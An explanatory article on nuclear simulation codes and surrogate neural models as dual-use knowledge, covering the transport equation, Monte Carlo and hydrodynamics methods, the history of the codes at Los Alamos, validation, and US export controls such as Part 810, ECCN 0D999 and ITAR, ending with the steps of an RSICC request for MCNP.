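# Nuclear simulation codes and AI surrogate models as dual-use knowledge

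## What nuclear simulation codes calculate

A nuclear simulation code is a program that solves physical equations numerically to predict how a nuclear system behaves. Engineers use these codes to calculate how thick a shielding wall has to be, how hot reactor fuel gets after a pump fails, or how a pellet of fusion fuel compresses under a laser pulse. Weapons scientists wrote the first ones, and the weapons laboratories still rely on codes descended from them. The codes are dual-use because civil and military work rest on the same physics, so governments restrict access to many of them.

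Researchers now train neural networks, called surrogate models, on the output of simulation codes. A surrogate model gives similar answers in a fraction of the time, and its file contains none of the original program. This raises the question of whether a government that controls a code should also control a network trained on its output. General-purpose AI models, such as chatbots and coding agents, raise a related question because they can explain, write and run the codes themselves. The answers to both questions depend largely on which of a code's several parts carries the sensitive knowledge.

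### The parts of a code

A working simulation needs equations, a numerical method, nuclear data and an input file. The equations are in textbooks. For neutrons, the central one is the transport equation, which balances the neutrons gained and lost at every point in space, at every energy and in every direction. The numerical method, implemented in the source code, turns that equation into arithmetic a computer can do. Nuclear data are tables of the probabilities that a neutron of a given energy will scatter off a given nucleus, be captured by it or split it. The user describes the object under study in the input file.

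Physicists have spent decades measuring nuclear data and reconciling the measurements. *The Monte Carlo Method and MCNP* (Sood, 2017) says that MCNP, the best-known neutron code, could not exist without this data. The tables behind its current libraries cover 556 isotopes, according to *A Review of 70 Years of Monte Carlo Development at Los Alamos* (Josey and Sood, 2023). The program and its data are sometimes supplied separately. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), which distributes American codes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, supplies MCNP version 6.3.1 without the data files and tells users how to download them from a Los Alamos website.

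The beginner's guide to OpenMC, an open-source neutron code, lists what an input file must contain. The user splits the object into regions of uniform composition, states which nuclides each material contains and at what density, sets the number of particles to simulate, and names the quantities the program should report. Apart from a few defaults, the program reports only what the user requests. The output is a set of numbers, such as the rate of fission in each fuel rod, the heat deposited in a wall or the dose behind it.

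A general-purpose simulation code contains no designs. The same program can calculate the dose in a hospital treatment room or the power in a reactor core, depending on the input file. A sensitive calculation therefore requires a sensitive input file as well as the program. Researchers train surrogate models on the code's inputs and outputs, so the training data can contain sensitive information even when the code does not.

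### Following neutrons

Neutron transport codes calculate where neutrons travel, at what energies, and what reactions they cause. They do this either by simulating individual neutrons with random numbers (the Monte Carlo method) or by solving the transport equation for the average neutron population on a grid (the deterministic method).

A Monte Carlo program follows one neutron at a time. ICTP's *OpenMC Course Introduction* (2025), slides from a workshop the Trieste physics centre held with the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the full loop. The program draws a starting position, direction and energy from the source. It then uses the nuclear data to draw a random distance to the next collision, and compares this with the distance to the edge of the current region. If the edge is nearer, the neutron crosses into the next region or leaks out of the model, and a leak ends its history.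 If the collision comes first, the program draws the nucleus struck and the type of reaction. Absorption ends the history. After a scattering collision, the program draws a new direction and energy and compares the distances again.

During the simulation, the program keeps running totals, called tallies, of the quantities the user wants to know. Each tally is averaged over random histories, so it has a statistical error. According to OpenMC's *Introduction*, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of particles. The error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many particles, and gaining one more decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many.

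Fission produces most of the neutrons in a reactor core, so the places where neutrons start depend on the result being calculated. The program therefore runs a first generation of N neutrons from a guessed distribution, records the sites where they cause fission, counts the N′ new neutrons, and starts the next generation from those sites. The ratio k = N′/N is the multiplication factor. The chain reaction sustains itself at a steady level when k = 1 and dies out when k is below 1. The program discards the early generations, sometimes hundreds of them, because the initial guess still affects them.

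Deterministic codes solve the transport equation without random numbers. The equation has seven variables: three for position, three for velocity (equivalent to direction and energy) and one for time. Dividing each into a hundred steps would give a hundred trillion cells, so programmers use coarser grids and other approximations, such as lumping neighbouring energies into groups. To average the nuclear data over a group properly, they need a fair idea of the answer beforehand. Deterministic codes can be fast, and they give a result for the whole object at once.

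Hutterer (2026) uses confetti to explain the two approaches in *From Monte Carlo to Exascale*, a history in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine. Running a Monte Carlo code is like throwing a billion pieces into a room and recording where each one lands, while running a deterministic code is like mapping their average density across the room. Users often run both to check one against the other. Monte Carlo involves fewer approximations, and analysts commonly treat its results as the standard for judging deterministic ones. Its main drawback is long computing time, which makes a faster substitute attractive.

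### Following material

A hydrodynamics code calculates how material moves, compresses and heats under pressure. These codes deal with compressible matter, including solids under enough pressure to make them flow. They solve equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Instead of nuclear data, they need tables or formulas that relate each material's pressure to its density and temperature.

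The programmer has to decide whether the grid moves with the material. In a Lagrangian code it does, so each cell always holds the same matter. This keeps the boundary between two materials sharp, but a strongly swirling flow tangles the grid. In an Eulerian code the grid stays fixed and the material flows through it, which avoids tangling but tends to blur the boundaries. Hutterer writes that Los Alamos scientists combined the two methods in the 1970s, and such hybrids remain in use.

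Shock waves are hard to simulate because pressure and density jump over a distance far smaller than a grid cell, which causes a naive program to produce spurious ripples. Programmers suppress the ripples by adding a friction-like term called artificial viscosity. Most treat it as a numerical adjustment, but the conference abstract *A modern concept of Lagrangian hydrodynamics* argues that it represents a real physical process and that accurate results require it.

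### From Los Alamos to civil use

Both families of code go back to the American bomb programme. Between 1943 and 1948, John von Neumann, Rudolf Peierls, Tony Skyrme and Robert Richtmyer devised Lagrangian methods for shock-driven flows, which they described in Los Alamos reports that the government declassified only decades later. The first computers were people with mechanical calculators, and Hutterer quotes a retired laboratory physicist who recalls that even a basic one-dimensional calculation was barely possible.

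Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method in 1946 while playing solitaire during an illness. He realized that he could estimate the odds of winning by laying out the cards a hundred times and counting the wins, instead of using combinatorics. Enrico Fermi had used statistical sampling by hand some fifteen years earlier but published nothing about it. Ulam told John von Neumann, who saw that the method suited neutrons. Josey and Sood describe the letter that von Neumann sent to Richtmyer in 1947, with an 81-step outline of a program. He proposed to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each and estimated that ENIAC, the first electronic computer, would need about five hours. A team that included John and Klara von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis ran the calculation in the spring of 1948. According to Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, it was the first Monte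 Carlo simulation on any computer and the first program in the modern style ever run. The main deterministic method, discrete ordinates, which follows neutrons along a fixed set of directions, originated at Los Alamos in 1953.

For the next two decades the laboratory wrote separate Monte Carlo codes for different jobs. In 1977 it merged its neutron and photon codes into MCNP, and in 1983 it released the program to the public through RSICC. The civil code descends directly from the early laboratory ones. Josey and Sood compared the random-number routine in a Los Alamos code from the early 1960s with the one in MCNP 6.3 and found that they were the same, except that the newer version has longer numbers, better constants and a safeguard against zero.

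By then the methods had spread to many fields outside weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The MCNP® Code* lists uses in medical physics, shielding, oil-well logging, reactor design, decommissioning and nuclear safeguards. The program is also used for criticality safety, which means preventing fissile material in storage, transport or processing from accidentally starting a chain reaction. RSICC's *Packages starting with M*, which covers just one letter of its catalogue, lists programs that model the radiation dose to astronauts, the spread of radioactive material in the oceans, meltdown accidents and the cost of shipping spent fuel.

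### Four codes in current use

MCNP simulates neutrons, photons, electrons and many other particles in three-dimensional objects of almost any shape. According to Sood, users had received about 20,000 copies by 2017, all subject to American export control.

SCALE is Oak Ridge National Laboratory's suite for criticality safety, reactor physics and shielding, with four deterministic and three Monte Carlo transport solvers. According to the laboratory's *SCALE Code System*, the suite has more than 9,000 users in 59 nations, and its main sponsor is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since February 2023 SCALE, like MCNP, has been subject to Part 810, the US Energy Department's regulation on nuclear technology and assistance given to foreigners.

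RELAP is a thermal-hydraulics code and belongs to neither family. It calculates how heat and coolant move through a reactor in normal operation and in accidents such as a burst pipe. More than 50 organisations in over 25 countries use the current version, which Idaho National Laboratory's *RELAP5-3D 4.x* describes as a controlled nuclear code with a special release process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distributes RELAP5 separately. The NRC's *Obtaining the Codes* states that American universities pay nothing for it but must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

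OpenMC, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing in 2011, uses the Monte Carlo method to simulate neutrons and photons. Anyone may download the program and its source code. Participants in the Trieste workshop ran it in a web browser on a free Google service.

OpenMC limits what control of MCNP can achieve. Both programs track neutrons by the same method and can use the same kind of data, so if the United States denies someone MCNP, that person can still use a capable neutron code. They would lack MCNP's wider range of particles and its longer record of checks against experiment.

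### Validation

A program can solve its equations correctly and still make wrong predictions if its data are inaccurate or the equations leave something out. Developers therefore distinguish verification, checking that the program does its mathematics correctly, from validation, checking its predictions against experiments. By 2017, Los Alamos was running about 10,000 test problems a day on MCNP, and Sood attributes users' confidence in the code to its performance on both kinds of test.

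The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* (2025) is the reference collection for criticality. Specialists reassess the measurements and uncertainties from experiments that brought fissile material close to a self-sustaining chain reaction, then describe each experiment so that an analyst can model it. The 2025 edition has more than 84,000 pages and contains 627 evaluations covering 5,184 configurations. An analyst calculates k for experiments that resemble the plant or container being assessed, checks how far the code's results differ from the benchmark values, and uses the difference to set the safety margin. Some of the handbook's data may be restricted.

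Validation applies only to conditions similar to those in the experiments a code has been compared with. Good agreement for low-enriched fuel in water gives little assurance about a different material at a different neutron energy. If nobody has compared a code with relevant measurements, its accuracy is unknown, so a user who has the program still needs evidence from experiments outside it to justify trusting the results.

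### Neural networks and weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to each sum, and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. The multipliers and some added constants are the network's weights. A small network has thousands of them, and a large language model has billions or more.

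The weights start out random, so the output is useless. In training, a program feeds the network an example with a known answer, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) make up the working model, and anyone who has the files can copy and run it.

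A surrogate model is trained on runs of a simulation code. Each example pairs the conditions the user specified with the results the code calculated. The conditions covered by those runs are the model's training range. In its basic form, training does not directly use the transport equation, the source code or the nuclear data. These affect the model's weights only through the code's results.

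## What reactor and weapons models have in common and where they differ

An item is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications, as nuclear simulation codes do. Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, gives this as a reason for American export controls. But the definition is broad enough to cover both a weapons code and a program that calculates steam pressure in a power station, and it does not indicate how much either would help someone design a weapon.

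For simulation codes, dual use can mean three things. Civil and military users have *shared equations* when their codes model the same physical laws. They have *shared software* when they run the same code, or codes built from the same parts. They have *shared validated predictions* when experiments have confirmed a code's results under the conditions that matter to both, so that a reactor engineer and a weapons designer could each trust those results. Users who share software also share equations, but they do not necessarily share validated predictions, which also depend on nuclear data, material properties and past experiments.

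### The transport equation

Monte Carlo and deterministic codes both rest on the transport equation. Adak, Vuchkov and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid TT/QTT discontinuous Galerkin method with fixed-matrix upwinding*, give it in a standard form, shown here without the symbols for position and time:

$$\frac{1}{v}\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t} + \hat{\Omega}\cdot\nabla\psi + \sigma\psi = \int_0^\infty\!\!\int \sigma_s(E'\to E,\ \hat{\Omega}'\cdot\hat{\Omega})\,\psi(E',\hat{\Omega}')\,d\hat{\Omega}'\,dE' + \chi(E)\int_0^\infty \nu\sigma_f(E')\,\phi(E')\,dE' + q$$

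The unknown is the angular flux $\psi$, which is the density of neutrons with a given position, energy $E$ and direction $\hat{\Omega}$ at a given time, multiplied by their speed $v$. The left side describes what happens to neutrons already in that state, and the right side describes how neutrons enter it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\frac{1}{v}\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t}$ | The change in the neutron population over time. |
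| $\hat{\Omega}\cdot\nabla\psi$ | Streaming: neutrons fly in straight lines out of one place and into the next. |
| $\sigma\psi$ | Loss by collision. The cross section $\sigma$ is the probability of a collision per unit of distance travelled. Any collision removes the neutron from its state, because the nucleus either absorbs it or changes its energy and direction. |
| The double integral | Gain by scattering. Neutrons that had another energy $E'$ and direction $\hat{\Omega}'$ collide and emerge with energy $E$ and direction $\hat{\Omega}$. |
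| The integral with $\chi$ | Gain by fission. The product $\nu\sigma_f$ is the number of new neutrons per unit of distance travelled, $\phi$ is the flux averaged over all directions, and $\chi(E)$ gives the energies at which the new neutrons appear. |
| $q$ | Neutrons from an external source. |

The user must also specify the neutrons present at the start and those entering through the outer surface. The equation omits collisions between neutrons, because neutrons are so much rarer than nuclei that one neutron almost never hits another.

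Nothing in the equation is specific to reactors or weapons. The cross sections represent the materials, and the input file gives their arrangement. The equation is a version of one that Ludwig Boltzmann devised for gases in 1872. Researchers discuss it openly, including Adak, who works at an Indian university, and Vuchkov, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American weapons laboratories.

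Many deterministic codes become specific to one kind of system when the user prepares the nuclear data. For each energy group $g$, they use a single average cross section:

$$\sigma^g = \frac{\int_g \sigma(E)\,W(E)\,dE}{\int_g W(E)\,dE}$$

The weight $W(E)$ is the assumed spread of neutron energies within the group. For a water-cooled core, an engineer chooses a spread typical of such cores. Two groups can be enough for some reactors that run on slow neutrons, while reactors that run on fast neutrons may need many more.

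A program supplied with two-group data for a water-cooled core is based on the same transport equation as a weapons code, but its answers for a very different system would be unreliable, so its military value is small. A user could replace the data, but would then need suitable cross sections and experiments to check the new results. General-purpose Monte Carlo codes such as MCNP and OpenMC are more widely applicable because they can use data at every energy instead of averages over energy groups.

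### A worked value of k

The multiplication factor k, the ratio of one generation of neutrons to the one before, is easiest to work out for an imaginary reactor so large that nothing leaks out. Physicists then write it k∞, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text, gives it as a product of four factors:

k∞ = ε × p × f × η

The formula applies to thermal reactors, where neutrons that have slowed down cause most fissions. These reactors supply nearly all nuclear electricity. The example below uses typical values for a thermal reactor and starts with 1,000 fast neutrons from fission.

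- A few of them split nuclei before slowing down, and the extra neutrons raise the total by 2 per cent to 1,020. The fast fission factor ε is 1.02.
- Uranium-238 captures some neutrons as they slow. The resonance escape probability p is 0.87, so about 887 reach low energy.
- Fuel absorbs 71 per cent of these, or about 630, while water, structural metal and control materials absorb the rest. The thermal utilization factor f is 0.71.
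- Some absorptions in the fuel cause no fission, but on average each yields 1.65 new neutrons. This is the reproduction factor η, and it gives a next generation of about 1,040.

The result is k∞ = 1.04. In a real core, some neutrons escape. If 97 per cent of the fast neutrons and 99 per cent of the slow ones stay inside, k is 1.04 × 0.97 × 0.99, or almost exactly 1, and the reactor runs at steady power. Small departures from 1 compound over many generations. The Department of Energy calculates that 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations when k is 1.002.

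Engineers use the formula mainly to see how the separate processes combine. To find k for an actual core, they run a transport code, which can account for every fuel rod and also works for fast reactors, where some of the four factors lose their meaning. The ratio k applies to any arrangement of fissile material, civil or military, but it shows only whether a chain reaction will grow, hold steady or die out. Calculating how material heats up and moves requires other equations.

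### Conservation laws and their civil uses

Hydrodynamics codes solve equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The mass in a region changes only when material flows in or out. Material speeds up, slows down or turns only when a force acts on it, and in these codes the main force comes from differences in pressure. The energy in a region changes only when material carries it across the boundary, pressure does work, heat or radiation enters or leaves, or a reaction releases energy.

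These laws determine the answer only when combined with pressure data for each material, known as its equation of state, because squeezing water, steel and hot gas by the same amount produces very different pressures. Two users running identical software can get results of very different quality if one has better material data.

Astrophysicists apply the conservation laws to exploding stars. Carmakers apply them to crashes, adding rules for how metal bends and tears, and fusion researchers use them to calculate how a laser compresses a fuel pellet. Civil and military work also share software and funding. Sandia National Laboratories says tools from the weapons simulation programme have changed how engineers design many other products. The Energy Department's science office and its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), jointly ran the Exascale Computing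 Project, whose *ECP Application Development Summaries* (2024) covers codes for scientific discovery, energy, economic competitiveness and national security.

### What weapons modelling adds

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. Simulation has since been central to keeping its weapons stockpile safe and reliable, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). Official descriptions of the stockpile programme include three things that an ordinary reactor calculation lacks.

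One difference is how many physical processes a single program has to calculate together. A reactor engineer can often calculate the neutrons with the fuel held still, then pass the heat to a separate program. In a weapons calculation, material moves and changes density while neutrons and radiation pass through it, so every part of the calculation affects the others at each step. The weapons laboratories call the programs that do this integrated codes. Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that these codes describe "what the nation knows about how nuclear weapons function". By this account, the source code contains sensitive knowledge, presumably including which processes to model in detail and which to approximate.

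The codes also need material properties at pressures and temperatures far beyond those in a power station, and some of these properties are classified. Los Alamos has a separate part of the programme for the models and databases behind the simulations. An FBI chart, *Input deck/input file information*, similarly separates source codes, data files and input files. It lists material properties and libraries of nuclear test results as data files, and descriptions of actual weapons as input files.

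US weapons scientists can validate their codes against past nuclear tests, but that record stopped growing in 1992. A reactor operator can compare a code with the plant's own instruments every day. Department of Energy planning documents describe a programme that combines the test record with newer non-nuclear experiments and simulation. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also describes experimental facilities and complex computer models as substitutes for explosive tests.

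Most of these accounts come from organisations that run the programme and have an interest in its budget, and outsiders cannot check the codes against the secret test record. But the accounts agree on what the work requires, and someone who lacked the material data and test results could not get them from the transport equation or the conservation laws.

### Four hard cases

A reactor transient code such as RELAP applies the conservation laws to water and steam in the minutes after a pump fails or a pipe breaks. Weapons codes use the same laws, but little else in RELAP applies to weapons design. Experiments on reactor cooling can validate its predictions for pipes, pumps and heated fuel rods, but they provide no evidence about weapon materials under extreme pressure.

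The United States still controls the export of reactor transient codes because weapons design is only one part of military nuclear work. A navy needs to know how a submarine's reactor behaves when a pump fails, and a government that wants plutonium for weapons needs reactors to produce it. Valentine notes that RSICC restricts the use of its codes for ship propulsion and that work on production reactors requires special government permission. A transient code can give validated predictions for these purposes if the military reactor resembles the civil reactors on which the validation experiments were based.

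A criticality safety calculation is closer to weapons work because it involves the same fissile elements. Valentine gives the storage and transport of commercial reactor fuel as an acceptable use of MCNP, and lists the NNSA's criticality safety programme among RSICC's sponsors. Neutrons behave the same way in a civil fuel store and a military one, so a benchmark experiment can support predictions for both. The civil and military calculations share the equations, the software and some of the validated predictions. However, these predictions cover only material at rest under ordinary conditions, and the analyst aims to show that k stays safely below 1. The result does not show how material would move or how much energy a chain reaction would release.

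An astrophysics code resembles a weapons code in the physics it simulates. A simulation of an exploding star combines shock waves, nuclear reactions and radiation passing through moving matter, at temperatures no reactor reaches. Astrophysicists check it against light from distant explosions and, for some processes, laboratory experiments. They do not need the properties of the solid materials in a weapon, and matching a star's brightness would not validate predictions about those materials. The weapons programme supports open research on such methods. Los Alamos describes collaborations with universities to advance computational physics, in which students can use the programme's supercomputers.

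Fusion-target codes are the hardest to classify. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) describes two, Lasnex (begun in 1970) and HYDRA (begun in 1994). Both calculate how laser light heats a target and how the fuel inside compresses and burns. The US government controls the export of both, though university researchers work with HYDRA.

The codes have a strong validation record. HYDRA's developers have compared it with experiments for 30 years. Before the December 2022 shot at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's 192-beam laser, they predicted that it would yield more than 2.5 times as much energy as the previous one. The shot achieved fusion ignition, and its yield fell within the predicted range.

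Earlier work shows how much this record depends on experiments and computing power. In 2007 the codes could not properly simulate the thin membrane that holds the fuel capsule, partly because computers were too slow. By 2014, with faster machines and measurements from the new laser, researchers had found that the membrane was scarring the capsule. They changed how the membrane held the capsule and measured the improvement that HYDRA had predicted.

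Most experiments at the facility support the weapons stockpile, and only a fraction aim at ignition. Fusion-target codes therefore share equations and software with weapons codes, and the American government treats some of their validated predictions as relevant to weapons. That relevance has limits. George Zimmerman, who created Lasnex, describes using the code to extrapolate to conditions that present lasers cannot reach, where laser experiments cannot directly confirm the results.

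### The declassification of laser-fusion research

Until the early 1990s, the United States kept significant parts of Livermore's laser-fusion experiments and models secret because the information might be relevant to nuclear weapons as well as to commercial energy, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Livermore scientists described their progress only in general terms, so colleagues in Japan, Germany and elsewhere lacked the detailed results.

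In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to declassify portions of the programme. A spokesperson told Physics Today that the decision was part of the "openness initiative" of Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy. According to a National Academies report, the initiative was announced on 7 December and its goal was "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy". The department also gave a more practical reason, which was that researchers in other countries were publishing work that in many cases duplicated earlier, secret American results.

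Neither reason for the decision depended on a change in the physics, and laser targets and weapons still had just as much in common afterwards. But foreign publications had made secrecy less effective, while American scientists still could not discuss their own results in detail. The department opened only part of the programme, which suggests it still thought some of the shared knowledge was worth protecting.

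Policy moved back towards secrecy in 1999. After allegations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered changes to the rules on computer security, foreign visits and declassification. Harvard's Belfer Center, which held a workshop on the dispute that November, notes that the accuracy of the allegations remained contested.

A later Department of Energy decision, the *Declassification Determination* that the Federation of American Scientists lists under April 2018, declassifies all Lasnex output for unclassified fusion targets, except data that other rules classify. Some of this output had apparently remained secret even though the targets were not. The determination does not mention the program's source code, which remains under export control. Classification rules therefore do not prevent researchers from publishing the declassified results or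 training a surrogate model on them.

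## How export control law treats simulation codes

Export control still applies to the Lasnex source code. It limits which foreigners may receive unclassified information, software and equipment, whereas classification limits who may see information at all.

Three US departments share control over exports of unclassified nuclear software. The Department of Energy applies Part 810 to technology that could help someone abroad produce nuclear material. The Department of Commerce keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers civil and dual-use goods, and the Department of State keeps the US Munitions List, which covers military goods. A code's treatment depends mostly on what people use it for, who receives it and whether its developers have published it, and depends little on the equations it contains.

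### What counts as an export

In the Commerce rules, software means one or more programs stored in a tangible form. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a reactor vessel. It can be recorded in blueprints, formulae and manuals, or passed on through teaching and advice. Part 810 calls the recorded kind "technical data" and the personal kind "assistance".

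The Departments of Energy and State classify computer programs differently. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) gives the use of computer codes as an example of technology. The regulation's definition of technical data also includes algorithms and computer codes that can affect, even indirectly, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). The State Department excludes software from its definition of technical data, which begins "Information, other than software", as quoted in Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data/Technology*.

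An export does not have to cross a border. If an American engineer explains controlled reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to China. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* calls it a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum there do not count as foreign nationals, so their colleagues can share the technology with them freely. The three sets of rules differ in other ways:

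| | Part 810 (Energy) | Commerce rules | State rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer program counts as | a form of technology | software, with its own entries | software, separate from technical data |
| A deemed export can involve | any controlled technology, including programs | technology and source code, but not compiled programs | technical data |
| For someone with several citizenships, officials consider | all of them, case by case | the most recent citizenship or permanent residence | every citizenship the person holds or has held |

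If an engineer was born in Iran, later became a French citizen and kept both passports, the Commerce Department would treat the engineer as French. The Department of Energy would consider both citizenships, and it advises employers to consult it in such cases.

### Part 810

Part 810 implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that bars anyone subject to American jurisdiction from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad without the Energy Secretary's authorization. The section covers civil power reactors because they make plutonium as a by-product.

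The regulation covers activities that include converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, producing heavy water, reprocessing spent fuel, and developing, building or running reactors. For a power station, the controls cover the reactor vessel and its contents, the equipment that regulates power, and the parts that hold or control the primary coolant, but not the turbines. The regulation also excludes mining, fusion reactors, and the storage and transport of spent fuel, unless the spent-fuel work relates to reprocessing.

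The activities covered by Part 810 relate to producing fissile material and do not include weapons design. Part 810 clearly covers a code that calculates how neutrons behave in a reactor core, but it does not obviously cover one that calculates how solids flow under a shock, which a weapons designer would need. Classified design information falls under a separate system called Restricted Data.

The Energy Secretary has issued a general authorization for exports of most technology to the countries listed in the regulation's Appendix A. Exporters using it need no advance approval but must report the activity within 30 days of starting it. Exports to any other country usually need a specific authorization, which the Secretary grants case by case with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Exports of enrichment,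 reprocessing and heavy-water technology need specific authorization for every destination.

*Generally authorized activities*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out a few general authorizations for unlisted countries, but none covers simulation codes as a class. One is for foreign employees whom an American nuclear plant has cleared to move around the site unescorted. Another is for safety advice to existing civilian reactors abroad, if the department approves it first.

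The main changes in 2025 and 2026 were additions to the country list. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, and *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added them to Appendix A that November. Wright approved Thailand in April 2026, which brought the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy. A Singaporean engineer therefore no longer needs case-by-case authorization to get a controlled reactor code.

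The additions did not change which activities are covered, but they do matter for software. In the November notice, the Department of Energy wrote that small firms' applications often include computer codes, and that a firm's first application could require up to 40 hours of legal help. The department has also been automating its online licensing system, e810.

### Which codes the department controls

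Part 810 describes activities and does not list programs by name, so users depend on distributors to tell them which codes need authorization. RSICC has published lists that do not match. In Valentine's 2023 presentation, one slide lists MCNP, SCALE, SOCKEYE and RELAP, with their variants, and the next leaves out SCALE.

The longer of Valentine's two lists is correct. RSICC now states that Part 810 applies to every version of both MCNP and SCALE. The shorter slide was probably left over from an earlier version of the talk, since SCALE came under Part 810 only four months before Valentine gave it. RSICC's 2016 *Software Export Control Agreement* mentions only RELAP, MCNP and programs derived from MCNP. Both slides include RELAP and SOCKEYE, which models the heat pipes that cool some small reactors.

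The department can bring an established program under Part 810 even when the program's physics has not changed, as it did with SCALE. RSICC distributed more than 10,000 copies of SCALE between 2010 and June 2023. People who already had older versions could still run them, although their licences continued to restrict how they could use them.

Storing spent fuel is normally outside Part 810, but an engineer who wants MCNP only to check a storage cask still has to comply with the regulation, because the same copy could also model a reactor core. The department has to control a general-purpose code according to everything it can do, and then rely on the user's promise about how they will use it.

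### ECCN 0D999

The Commerce Control List identifies goods by short codes called Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs. ECCN 0D999, headed "Specific Software", contains three kinds of program:

- software for neutronic calculations or modelling
- software for radiation transport calculations or modelling
- software for hydrodynamic calculations or modelling.

In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, current to 12 August 2026, entry 0D999 requires a licence for only two destinations, North Korea for anti-terrorism reasons and Iraq for regional stability reasons. Separate embargoes and sanctions in American law restrict exports to other countries.

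In 1999 President Clinton decided to ease sanctions on North Korea, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), then the Commerce Department's export office, allowed most unlisted goods to go there without a licence. It kept a licence requirement for some items by creating new entries, including 0D999, that applied only to North Korea. The government later added Iraq. The North Korean part now makes little difference because Commerce again requires a licence for almost everything sent there except food and medicine.

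0D999 restricts neutronic and hydrodynamic software much less than Part 810 restricts reactor codes. Under Part 810, an exporter needs specific authorization for every country outside the 51 approved destinations, while under 0D999 an exporter needs a licence for only two countries. The two rules do not apply to the same copy of a program, because the Commerce list, which includes 0D999, excludes items that another agency controls exclusively. MCNP therefore comes under Part 810, even though it fits the Commerce description "software for neutronic calculations".

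Much of the remaining software is for hydrodynamics. A general code for shock waves and flowing metal does not help produce nuclear material, so Part 810 does not cover it, and 0D999 barely restricts it. This light treatment is easier to defend in practice than in principle. Weapons work depends on such codes more than reactor work does, but they have many civil users and are of limited use to a weapons designer who lacks the classified data.

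Commerce also has a reserve entry, ECCN 0D521, for software that appears nowhere else on the list but gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage". Officials can add a program to this entry without first creating a permanent category. Licensing is much stricter under 0D521 than under 0D999, with almost no exceptions.

### Category XVI of the Munitions List

The State Department administers the Munitions List through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) rewrote five categories, including Category XVI, "Nuclear Weapons Related Articles", as part of a wider effort to replace broad descriptions with specific ones.

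Category XVI now covers tools that model the environments a nuclear detonation creates, such as blast, heat and radiation, or the effects of those environments on equipment, structures and people. A typical example is a program that predicts whether a satellite's electronics would survive a nearby explosion. Exporters need a licence to send such tools to almost any country.

The category covers what happens after a weapon goes off, while the Atomic Energy Act covers the weapon's design. The category also does not depend on hardware, whereas most export controls on software apply only to programs for a listed machine. In the same 2014 rule, the State Department rejected a request to remove simulation software from the category for military training equipment, replying that the software itself was the object of control in that category.

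General transport codes are a borderline case. A user could set the radiation from a detonation as the source in MCNP and calculate the dose behind a wall. Category XVI has no phrase such as "specially designed" that would clearly exclude such a code. But RSICC distributes MCNP under Part 810 to thousands of civil users, which suggests that the government considers a program's normal purpose rather than everything a user could make it do.

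The State Department also has jurisdiction over software for reactors that drive ships, vehicles or spacecraft. The Commerce list mentions it only to refer exporters to the ITAR.

### One request for MCNP

Suppose an engineer at a German company wants to use MCNP to check that spent fuel in a storage cask cannot start a chain reaction. This case is fairly easy because Germany is on the Appendix A list.

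A researcher requesting a simulation code from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) must register under her full name and declare every citizenship she holds. She has to use her work email address, because RSICC does not accept Gmail and similar accounts. RSICC will deliver the code only within the country where her employer is.

Next she writes a statement explaining how she will use the code. RSICC wants this in the first person because regulators need to know her own purpose, not her company's. She names the type of calculation and the type of system, and declares any work on fuel-cycle plants, ships or spacecraft. If she wants the source code, she has to explain why the compiled program is not enough, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has to approve the request because she is not an American.

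RSICC checks her company against the government's lists of barred parties, and her request goes through an export control review and a nonproliferation review. According to Valentine, between fiscal years 2021 and 2023 a general approval cost $950, a request that needed federal approval $1,188, and cloud access $1,746, though American nuclear engineering departments paid nothing.

She then signs two agreements. The single-user licence allows only her to use the program, for the stated purpose and while she works for that employer. She may not pass on the program or any variant of it. In the export control agreement, she promises that her work has no connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and accepts that military and space uses need US government sponsorship. If she changes jobs, she must prove she has disposed of her copy before RSICC will process a new request. RSICC now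 delivers its software by download, but its instructions for proving disposal still ask for photographs of the broken DVDs.

If a company installs MCNP on a shared computing cluster, every system administrator who could open the files needs a personal licence for that exact version, even if they never run it. The company has to send RSICC a list of users every November. Colleagues in another country cannot log in unless they have a special multi-organization licence.

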